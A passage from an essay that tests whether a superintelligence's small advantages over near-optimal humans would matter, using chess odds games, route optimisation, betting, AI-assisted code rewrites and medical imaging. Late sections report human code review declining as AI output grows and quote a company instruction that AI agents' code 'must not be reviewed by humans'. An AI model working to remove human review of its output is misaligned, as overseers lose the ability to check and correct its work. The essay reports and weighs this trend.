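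The races show both that tiny margins can decide who gets the money and that the total prize is limited. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, though even the fastest firms lose races. The researchers estimated that the races cost investors about 0.005 per cent of the value traded. A superintelligence that won every race could take no more than the money in them, and any further speed would gain it nothing.

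### Starting a piece down

In most real contests the two sides don't start level. Chess players have long allowed for this with odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The handicap that makes the contest even measures the stronger player's advantage.

According to Astral Codex Ten, when engines first overtook top players, a handicap of one pawn was enough to let the players win again. Giving up a knight, which is worth about three pawns, proved harder for engines. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), by the open-source engine project Leela Chess Zero, reports that Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. It also reports that a new version of the project's own engine, trained specially for odds games, won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster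 Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move for each side.

Other strong players also lost to Leela despite starting with extra material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six with an extra knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 with an extra knight. Nakamura then lost another fast match 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

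People do much better with more time. Benjamin was leading 4–3 before the last game of his slower knight-odds match, according to a message from Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166, each started with an extra rook against the engine. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games, of which the engine won 18, drew eight and lost five. From these and other results, it estimates that at this speed a player would need a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight.

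Fast games allow larger handicaps. In March 2026 the engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat it over 30 games. Most of the players had three minutes plus a second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14. According to the same account, the engine's results should get noticeably worse with each extra minute. Some of its advantage at these speeds therefore comes from quickness rather than the quality of its moves.

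These were mostly informal matches, and the people who reported them also built or ran the engines. But they show two things about small advantages. First, a material advantage can cancel a difference in skill. A player rated 2600 would almost always lose a level game to the engine, but can play it evenly with an extra knight and enough time. People who own the factories, write the laws and command the armies may likewise have a large material advantage at the start of a rivalry with a superintelligence.

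Second, people can waste a large head start through small errors. In Jerusalem, everyone who won had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess. Some people scored 90 to 92 per cent and lost, despite starting with an extra rook. The engine kept positions complicated and waited for mistakes. *Game Intelligence* notes that engine evaluations usually assume both sides will play like the engine, which a person short of time doesn't do. As in poker, an opponent who plays for your mistakes may do much better than your average error suggests.

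### When the reply works outside games

To apply the reply to business or war, we need to know how much luck there is, how many separate decisions there are, and how the prize is divided.

Suppose two delivery firms bid for the same contracts, and the customer always takes the lower bid. One firm's better routes make its costs 1 per cent lower, and it passes the saving on. Both firms also misjudge the cost of each job, which gives their bids errors with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The difference between the two firms' errors then has a standard deviation of about 7 per cent, and the better firm wins 56 per cent of the contracts, equivalent to r = 23. If each firm's errors had a standard deviation of only 1 per cent, the better firm, with the same routes, would win 76 per cent of the contracts, equivalent to r = 116, because luck would matter less.

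With the larger errors, the firm needs to bid for about 210 contracts to be 95 per cent sure of winning more than its rival. A firm that bids every working day would reach that number within a year. But it would have only 56 per cent of the contracts. It could drive its rival out of business only if its winnings made it stronger, or if the rival could not survive on 44 per cent.

Some rivalries involve far fewer decisions. Suppose a war turns on 20 major decisions with independent luck. For a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead, one side would need an edge of about 0.37 standard deviations per decision, 18 times the edge in the first model. An edge that large might not be achievable if the other side's generals are already near the best possible. A trading firm that makes 100,000 independent trades needs an edge of only 0.005 standard deviations per trade for the same chance.

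The reply therefore works best for trading, online auctions and other activities that repeat a similar contest thousands of times, and for contests with almost no luck and a single winner. It is weakest for rivalries settled by a few big decisions, unless each big decision is the result of thousands of small ones, as might be the case in a military campaign. Even then, a few bad decisions near the top could outweigh many good ones further down.

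Many important activities are not contests. A doctor choosing a dose for a patient doesn't have to beat another doctor, and if the usual dose is already nearly ideal, a better doctor can help that patient only a little. The reply that small advantages decide contests doesn't apply here, so the strength of the ceiling argument depends on how much that small improvement matters to the patient. Some activities are partly contests. A farmer who grows 2 per cent more wheat feeds 2 per cent more people, but may also undercut a neighbour who was barely making a living.

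## What a few per cent is worth over many decisions

Even without a rival to beat, someone who makes thousands of decisions can gain by improving each one slightly, because the small gains add up. When profit margins are thin, even a small saving is large compared with profit, which economists call leverage. Gains also compound if each one helps to produce the next. Adding up never gets past the limit in the ceiling argument, but leverage and compounding can, mostly for whoever makes the gain and much less for society as a whole.

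### Adding up

If better planning shortens every delivery route in a country by 2 per cent, the total distance also falls by 2 per cent. If some routes improve more than others, the overall percentage saving is an average weighted by route length, so it can't exceed the percentage saving on the most improved route. The number of routes affects how much money is saved but not the percentage.

Small savings on each route can add up to a lot of money at a company the size of UPS. The parcel company spent about ten years building and introducing ORION, a program that plans the order in which each of its 55,000 American drivers visits the day's 140 to 160 customers. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost at $295 million and the total savings by December 2015 at $320 million. They expected ORION to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year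 once every driver was using it. Those yearly savings come to only about 7 miles per driver per working day, and 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the company's 2015 revenue of $58 billion.

Holland and his colleagues all worked at UPS, and the group that verified the savings had no stake in the project but was part of the company's finance department. BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, gives a similar saving of six to eight miles per route per day in its case study *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), but its information came largely from interviews with UPS staff, so this isn't an independent check. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, repeats the savings but puts the cost at $250 million.

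Few people at UPS believed its delivery operations could improve. But when its routing software, ORION, changed the usual routes, its changes were better on average than the drivers' own, partly because it sent them back to the same neighbourhood less often. Some drivers still beat it. The first version chose the shortest routes, but it failed because they changed from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers lost time looking for packages.

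ORION orders each van's stops but doesn't assign packages to vans. Delivery centres kept improving after the first year, partly because planners could estimate route times more accurately and divide packages among vans better. Reordering stops could not have produced that gain, so there can be more room for improvement in a whole task than in one part of it.

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. Google DeepMind looked for a better way to match jobs to machines using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the resulting rule had been in use for over a year and recovered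 an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

In a fleet of a million machines, the gain over Google's previous rule would be like getting 7,000 extra machines, though that is still only 0.7 per cent of the total. We can't tell from this figure how far the new rule is from the best possible one.

A large improvement to one part of a process can also improve the whole only slightly. AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time.

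Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports some larger percentages. The system cut the data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20 per cent, and helped to shrink the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. It also improved FM Logistic's routes by 10.4 per cent over an already heavily optimised method, saving more than 15,000 km a year. That is distance travelled by warehouse staff, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

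The FM Logistic figure comes from the customer and from Google, which sells the system. If it is right, specialists who had already worked hard on a routing problem still left a gap of at least 10 per cent, which counts against the first step of the ceiling argument. But the saving in kilometres is small, roughly one ten-thousandth of what UPS expected to save.

### Leverage on thin margins

In an earlier example, a 2 per cent saving on driving raised a low-margin firm's profit by a third. In general, the percentage rise in profit is the percentage saved on transport multiplied by the ratio of transport costs to profit. For a firm with a revenue of 100 and costs of 97, including 30 for transport, a 2 per cent saving on transport cuts total costs by only 0.6 per cent but raises profit by a fifth, from 3.0 to 3.6. With a profit of 1, the same saving would raise profit by 60 per cent, and with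 a profit of 10, by 6 per cent. Cost increases also have a magnified effect on profit, so a 10 per cent rise in transport costs would leave the firm with a profit of 3 making nothing.

UPS has a higher profit margin, so the effect is smaller. The $300–400 million a year it expected ORION to save equalled 6 to 8 per cent of its 2015 net profit of $4.8 billion, although tax would reduce the gain.

A firm can keep a saving like this only while its rivals' costs stay higher. Suppose every firm in the trade adopts the same method and makes a profit of 3.6 at a price of 100. Any of them could charge 99.8, take customers from the others and still make 3.4 on the same amount of business. The others would have to match that price or lose customers, and the price would keep falling until firms were making just enough to stay in the trade. If that is a profit of 3, the price would settle at about 99.4.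 Customers would pay 0.6 per cent less, and the firms would make the same profit as before they adopted the method. Firms can keep more of the saving if there are few competitors or customers find it hard to switch.

Rivals can often match a saving by buying the technology instead of inventing it. Salisbury (2026), in *ArrowXL reduces fleet mileage in home delivery operations*, reports that the delivery firm ArrowXL cut its mileage by 13 per cent with route-planning software from another company, Descartes. Since July 2026, any firm has been able to buy access to AlphaEvolve.

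ORION is harder to copy, because UPS has patented much of it, keeps the details of the algorithm secret and built its own corrected maps. Developing it also cost up to $74 million, since BSR reports that testing and deployment took more than 75 per cent of the budget. A firm with 550 drivers that saved as much per driver as UPS would save only $3–4 million a year, so it would need about 20 years to recover the development cost alone. It would do better to buy software from a supplier that can spread the cost over many customers.

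Even a company that keeps its savings may not pull ahead. According to The Spokesman-Review's *UPS to cut another 30,000 jobs in sweeping cost-savings push* (2026), UPS cut its costs by about $3.5 billion in 2025, roughly ten times what it expected ORION to save each year. Its shares still fell 21 per cent that year, when it also faced high labour costs and disruption to international trade.

### Compounding

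Gwern's argument relies on compound growth. If someone's wealth grows 1 per cent a year faster than it otherwise would, it will be about 35 per cent larger after 30 years, because 1.01³⁰ is about 1.35. Gwern remarks that an edge of 1 per cent a year in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune. That is true for someone who already manages a fortune. If $1 billion earns 6 per cent a year instead of 5, it will be worth $1.4 billion more after 30 years. The same edge on $10,000 adds $14,000.

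A route that is 2 per cent shorter this year will still be only 2 per cent shorter in 30 years, but the saving compounds if the owner reinvests it and earns a return on it. Suppose the firm with a profit of 3 has 30 of capital and reinvests all its profit at the same rate of return. It grows by 10 per cent a year. With a profit of 3.6, it would grow by 12 per cent a year and be about 72 per cent larger after 30 years. If rivals copied the better routes after three years and the extra profit disappeared, it would be only about 6 per cent larger.

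Gwern argues that something similar happens to people. The measured differences between them are small, but the effects of intelligence build up over a lifetime while luck tends to cancel out, so these differences affect who gets rich or does leading research. He also suggests that some achievements depend on the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone with 10 per cent more of all three would then achieve 33 per cent more.

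Not all of the differences are small. In one of his examples, some people can repeat three digits backwards and others seven. Some of the outcomes he lists, such as places at elite universities, are also limited in number, so when one person gets a place, someone else misses out. His argument is therefore better evidence that small advantages change who succeeds than that they increase how much people achieve in total.

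### A bettor with a small edge

In betting, a small edge can compound into a large gain. Suppose someone picks the winner 54 per cent of the time, at even odds, and stakes 8 per cent of their current wealth on each bet. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.92. Over 1,000 independent bets, the median bettor wins 540 and ends with 1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰, or about 25 times the original sum. As a forecaster, this person looks barely better than a coin. Giving each pick a 54 per cent chance produces a Brier score of 0.2484, which is 0.6 per cent better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent.

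At even odds, median wealth grows fastest if the bettor stakes a share of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The table shows how sharply the result depends on the edge.

| Chance of picking the winner | Best stake | Median wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 1.2 times the original |
| 52% | 4% | 2.2 times |
| 54% | 8% | 25 times |
| 58% | 16% | About 380,000 times |

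The size of the stake matters as much as the edge. If the person who is right 54 per cent of the time staked 16 per cent of their money on each bet instead of 8, their median result after 1,000 bets would be a loss of about 5 per cent. Even with the best stake, 8 per cent, about 11 per cent of such bettors would lose money.

These figures assume that the bettor can always find someone to take the other side of the bet. At the rate in the third row, £1,000 would become £1 trillion after about 6,500 bets. Long before that, the bets would be larger than anyone could or would accept.

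Large bets also move the price. Suppose a contract pays £1 if an event happens, its true chance is 54 per cent, and the price starts at 50p. If the price rises by 1p for every million contracts someone buys, it is worth buying only until the price reaches 54p. The buyer then has 4 million contracts at an average of 52p, with an expected profit of £80,000. Even someone with £1 billion can't expect to make more than that on this bet, and £80,000 is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of their wealth. At that level of wealth, profits add up from one bet to the next but barely compound.

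Bets also often win or lose together. Suppose the bettor places ten bets at a time, stakes 8 per cent on each, and all ten depend on the same election result. Together they are one bet of 80 per cent, and a few such losses would almost wipe out the bettor. The safer choice is to stake 0.8 per cent on each, or 8 per cent in total. But then the 1,000 bets are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the median bettor's wealth grows by a factor of only 1.4.

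### What society gains

The bettor's winnings come from other people's losses. Betting may make prices more accurate, which could help others plan, but it doesn't create the money the bettor wins. The firm with better routes does save real resources, but society gains only the 0.6 that the firm no longer spends on transport, however large that is relative to its profit. Competition determines how much of that gain goes to customers and how much to the owners.

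Compounding could still make society much richer if a superintelligence raised the growth rate of the whole economy for decades, but closing small gaps can't do this. Suppose every task in the economy costs 5 per cent more than the best possible way of doing it, and a superintelligence finds improvements that add one percentage point to growth each year. It would run out of improvements after about five years, with output about 5 per cent higher. Adding a point every year for 30 years would require enough room for improvement to raise output by about 35 per cent. That could come from new products and technologies, or from tasks where people are much further from the best possible, but someone who thinks people are close to the best possible everywhere would deny that so much room exists.

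The division of wealth can change much more than the total. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth, and one investor's wealth grows 1 per cent a year faster than the other's. After 30 years, that investor will own 57 per cent of their combined wealth, and after a century 73 per cent, even if the total hasn't grown.

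## Speed, copies and people who use tools

An optimality gap doesn't measure how long an answer took to find. If a person and a machine both find routes 5 per cent longer than the shortest, they are equal under the ceiling argument, even if the machine finishes a hundred thousand routes while the person finishes one. A superintelligence could therefore have a large advantage on tasks where its answers are no better than people's.

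### How long people take

Dry and colleagues timed their 40 participants as well as measuring their routes. Participants took about 1.7 seconds per point, plus about six seconds to get started. To separate thinking from drawing, the researchers timed five other people tracing routes that earlier participants had drawn, and subtracted those times. The table uses the straight lines they fitted to the results.

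| Points | Total time | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 30 | 58 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 60 | 1 min 49 s | 1 min 6 s |
| 120 | 3 min 32 s | 2 min 11 s |
| 1,904,711 (extrapolated) | 38 days | 24 days |

The estimate for the world tour, in the last row, extrapolates the line far beyond the data. A curve on which the time per point rises slowly with the number of points fitted almost as well and gives 114 days. Even at one second per city, a person would need 22 days without rest.

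The line gives about three minutes for a person to draw a route through 100 points. A computer can apply the simple farthest-insertion rule to 10,000 problems of that size in seven seconds, so it could draw about 250,000 routes in those three minutes. Its routes would probably be slightly better than the person's.

Extra routes are useful only if somebody needs them. A UPS driver with 150 stops could plan the day's route in about four and a half minutes at this pace, and all 55,000 drivers could do this at the same time. Speed matters little for a task like this, where many people can work in parallel and nothing changes before they finish.

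### The gap at the deadline

Speed matters much more when the problem keeps changing. Suppose a dispatcher has to plan a route through 100 stops in a square with sides of length 1, and new orders arrive every two minutes. At the pace Dry and colleagues measured, the dispatcher can plan only about 66 stops before the problem changes. If the van visits the other 34 in the order they were received, the legs between them total about 17.7, more than twice the length of the shortest route through all 100 stops (7.76). With one more minute, the dispatcher could have planned a full route about 11 per cent longer than the shortest.

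A sensible dispatcher would hurry, but nobody knows much about how quickly people's routes get worse when they hurry. Dry's participants had no time limit. An earlier experiment had only six participants, and the three who worked to a deadline were the researchers themselves.

Extra time can also improve answers. The students in Acuña and Parada's championship came much closer to the best route by retrying, but they spent about five and a half minutes on each problem. A planner as good as those students that could make all its attempts in a second would come just as close even under a tight deadline. So if people have less time in real jobs than in experiments, there is more room to improve on human performance than the usual measurements suggest.

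### Copies

Copies of a mind could matter even if each one were no faster or better than a human. Gwern considers whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would run a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. The copy would be no better than the original at hard problems, but people could run as many copies as they had computers for. Gwern argues that millions or billions of such minds would radically change society through their numbers alone. He gives the example of Go, where producing a human champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, while DeepMind's program AlphaZero can run on another computer as soon as someone copies the file.

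Smith makes the economic version of this point in his Noahpinion essay. The birth rate limits the number of human minds, and nobody knows how to raise it much. But AI is ordinary physical capital, like a factory, so a society can build more of it by reinvesting part of what it produces. Smith compares this to suddenly being able to manufacture land in any city. Building more AI would cost money, and physical work would also need robots, but the result could be another industrial revolution even if a machine is no cleverer than a person.

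Copying a system doesn't affect the third step of the ceiling argument, because a copy's answer is no closer to the optimum than the original's. It does weaken the fourth step, that small gains in quality have small consequences, because the consequences no longer depend only on quality.

Copies help most when the work divides into separate pieces. They add less to a single decision, since a thousand copies of one forecaster with the same information will give roughly the same forecast. Combining 83 students' routes worked so well partly because the students made different mistakes.

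### A program rewritten in 11 days

A 2026 software project suggests how much copies can do when the work can be divided among them. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. He had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to replace Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days.

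Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. For the full job, he set up about 50 automated workflows, in which one copy of Claude wrote code and at least two others looked for mistakes in it. At the peak, 64 copies were running and writing about 1,300 lines a minute. The copies got in each other's way at first because they shared a folder and some ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' work, so Sumner banned those commands. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but nothing compiled, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours. Much of the remaining time was spent getting Bun's tests to pass.

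The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, roughly 33 times as long as the job took. He wanted the new program to behave like the old one, which left little room for better answers, so nearly all of the gain came from speed and from running many copies of the model. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed, and it also fixed 128 older ones.

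This is Sumner's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His estimate of a year is for doing the project by hand, which nobody attempted and which he says the team would never have done. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reports signs of the unreleased version of Bun inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in use, but not his estimate of the time saved.

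The task also suited copies unusually well. Copies could divide up Bun's 1,448 Zig files, and the project already had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. A company that wants a better strategy has no such tests.

### A person with a solver

Chollet argues that people can mostly get machines' speed and memory from tools. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. When a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. On this view, a superintelligence should fairly be compared with a person or team using the best tools available.

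For routes, this objection succeeds completely. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999) note that even before modern solvers, operations researchers had computers find part of a route and people complete it. Now a solver can find the whole route. The table compares five baselines on random sets of 30 points. The gaps for people come from the Adelaide experiment, with its best student standing in for an expert. The times for people working unaided come from Dry's straight line.

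| Baseline | Average gap | Most that a perfect route could save | Time for one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 5.0% | 4.8% | About a minute |
| Expert (best of 83 students) | 1.7% | 1.7% | About a minute |
| Team (83 routes combined by computer) | 0.8% | 0.8% | About 80 minutes of people's time |
| Person with a solver | 0% | Nothing | About 30 seconds, if the person enters one point a second |
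| AI alone, with a solver | 0% | Nothing | Under a second |

Someone who says AI beats people at planning routes by 5 per cent is using the first row as the baseline, but a delivery firm would use the fourth.

The objection becomes less informative as the tools get better. If the tool can be the superintelligence itself, people with AI can always match AI by copying its answers, so the claim that AI can't beat them is nearly true by definition. Gwern makes a related point about an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. The ant might eventually work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. Similarly, a person using a route solver chooses the problem and decides whether to use the route, but the solver plans it.

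The fair baseline therefore depends on the question. People using existing tools are the right baseline for measuring how much more a society could produce with a superintelligence than with those tools. AI alone must be one of the baselines for testing whether people's own judgement would still add anything.

People also exchange information with tools slowly. In the table, the person with the solver spends nearly all the time entering points. This delay disappears if the points are already in a file, which is how people get routes through thousands of cities. But much of what people know isn't in a file, and explaining it to a machine can take longer than doing the job themselves.

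Smith argues that teams have a similar problem. Each member can notice only patterns simple enough for one mind, and must then put them into words for the others. He thinks AI could work with patterns too large and diffuse for anyone to explain, so a group of people with ordinary computers might never catch up. He offers this as a possibility, and his main evidence is that language models learned to write fluently after researchers had failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules.

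### When human input stops helping

In chess, the best-known case of a person and a machine working as a team, people could for some years still improve slightly on an engine's choices. Gwern wrote that by 2018 the human in these teams, often called centaurs, no longer added anything to the machine's play. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. They treat chess as an exception, so it matters how often this happens in other work.

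According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams did worse at making decisions but better at creating content, and there was no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

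*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the review's results depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did most of the searching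 and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI sets a demanding standard. Researchers identify the stronger partner after seeing the results, so when the two are close, whichever was luckier sets the standard. Results also varied widely between experiments, and people recruited from online work sites benefited less from AI than others did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that trained people with familiar tools would do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments might explain this.

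A person who always accepted a stronger AI's answers would do as well as the AI, so if people using the AI do worse than it does alone, they must sometimes overrule it when it is right. They also follow it when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when what they believed was an AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

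The baseline set by a person with tools therefore shifts as AI improves. While people are better than AI at a task, adding AI usually helps them, and the objection holds. Once AI is clearly better, a person can match it only by letting it decide, as in chess. We can't tell from the average results how many tasks have reached that point.

### The part that can't go faster

Amdahl's law, from computer science, limits how much faster a job can go when only part of it can be sped up. If 20 per cent of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most five times faster, because that 20 per cent still takes as long as before. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a machine can speed up 80 of them. If it does that part 10 times faster, the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. If it does that part 100 times faster, the job still takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times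 faster overall.

This supports the doubt that a superintelligence would change much, but for a different reason than the ceiling argument. It limits how quickly work gets finished, no matter how far people are from the best possible answer.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually check before adding them. Across the 196,212 pull requests the researchers analysed, the average developer went from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Other things at the company also changed over that period, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

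The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by asking less of them:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

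These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had required comments on 39 per cent of all changes, and reviewers had written no more than they did, its output could have grown only about 1.7 times instead of 3.1. Careful reading by people hardly sped up, and the company got past that limit by doing without it more often.

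He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. But these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also warn that the setting was favourable, with no limit on spending on AI tools, so other firms may gain less.

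Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. In a typical quarter, the share of changes that humans reviewed was about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. Some developers want to remove human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people must stay accountable at every step.

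Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows why the pressure to skip full human review is so strong. It added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read them all once, which would erase most of the speed-up. Sumner instead relied on the tests and on copies of Claude that checked each other's code, and he read samples of the output himself.

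Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this. They wrote that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the person either ends up doing so without really checking or loses out to a less safe system that doesn't require approval. They prefer to keep control through methods that take less of people's time, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If those methods work, the fixed part of many jobs could shrink without much loss of safety, and the limit on speed would rise.

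Other fixed parts don't depend on anyone's choice of procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations. They also note that AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years go on trials with patients, doing everything else instantly would make the process only 1.7 times faster. Copies could run more trials at once, and a better choice of drugs could avoid some failed ones, but each trial would still have to last long enough to see whether the patients improved.

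## Problems people cannot perceive or have no benchmark for

Most problems, unlike finding short routes, have no known best answer to compare people's answers with. The first step of the ceiling argument extends findings from a few measurable tasks to hard problems in general.

### How researchers choose their tasks

An experiment on optimality gaps needs a task whose best answer, or a good bound on it, is known. Volunteers must also be able to understand the task in a minute and attempt it with some success. Tasks that use dots on a flat screen meet both conditions. Problems that people can't begin to solve meet neither, so the largest gaps tend to go unmeasured.

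Suppose people come within 5 per cent of the best answer on 20 of 100 kinds of problem and are far from it on the other 80. If those 20 are the only kinds people can picture, psychologists who study only those will find that people are nearly optimal, just as they would if people were nearly optimal on all 100.

We might also expect people to be best at the tasks that are easiest to measure, because the feedback that helps experts learn also lets researchers score their work. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala says that experts learn from practice with feedback. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well in this classification, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform poorly.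 A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right.

Even where a benchmark exists, its answer key can hide how much better than people a machine could do. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that many AI benchmarks treat people's answers as the truth. If the correct answer for a scan is whatever most of five radiologists say, a machine that spots a tumour all five missed will lose a mark. Scoring against people's answers is reasonable for some tasks, since a sentence means whatever its readers generally take it to mean, but a biopsy could show that the five radiologists were wrong.

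The route experiments can't show whether people do well or badly on unmeasured problems, so we need other evidence.

### Signals in medical images

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Eye doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but they had no way to tell a patient's sex from one. When shown one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network rated the man's as more likely to be male about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average.

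Poplin's team could find this out because they trained and tested the network on each patient's recorded sex, which doesn't depend on what a doctor can see. If they had used doctors' guesses as the labels, the network would have learned to imitate those guesses.

Nobody had thought of telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph as a task, so no psychologist would have chosen it to study human performance. But people can learn some of it. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to do it and examined which parts of the images affected its answers. This suggested 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, five of which held up in two further sets of photographs. Men's blood vessels, for example, were longer and had more branches. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists,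 who did no better than chance before the training and much better afterwards.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On the same measure, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the networks scored between 91 and 99 per cent on chest X-rays. Radiologists can't do this. Obvious cues such as body weight and disease predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered out so much of the image that a person could no longer tell it was an X-ray.

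Some of this signal may come from the equipment rather than the patient. William Lotter found in a 2024 Nature Communications paper that networks' predictions of race depended partly on how hospitals took and processed the images. If staff use certain X-ray settings more often for one group of patients, a network can learn to predict race from those settings. Such a shortcut, as researchers call it, would teach a doctor nothing about the body. Gichoya's networks also worked on images from hospitals they hadn't trained on, so any shortcut they used can't be specific to one hospital.

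These cases show that images contain information that trained experts miss, but this information is of little use because patients' records already give their sex and usually their race. Poplin's team also tried a more useful task, predicting who would have a heart attack or a similar event within five years. On the 50-to-100 scale, the network scored 70 from the photograph alone. A standard calculator scored 72 using facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking, which a nurse can collect with a blood-pressure cuff and a short form.

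### A problem too large to hold in mind

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. In the posts that Gwern criticises, Naam cited some kinds of protein folding as problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Theorists had also proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard in simplified models.

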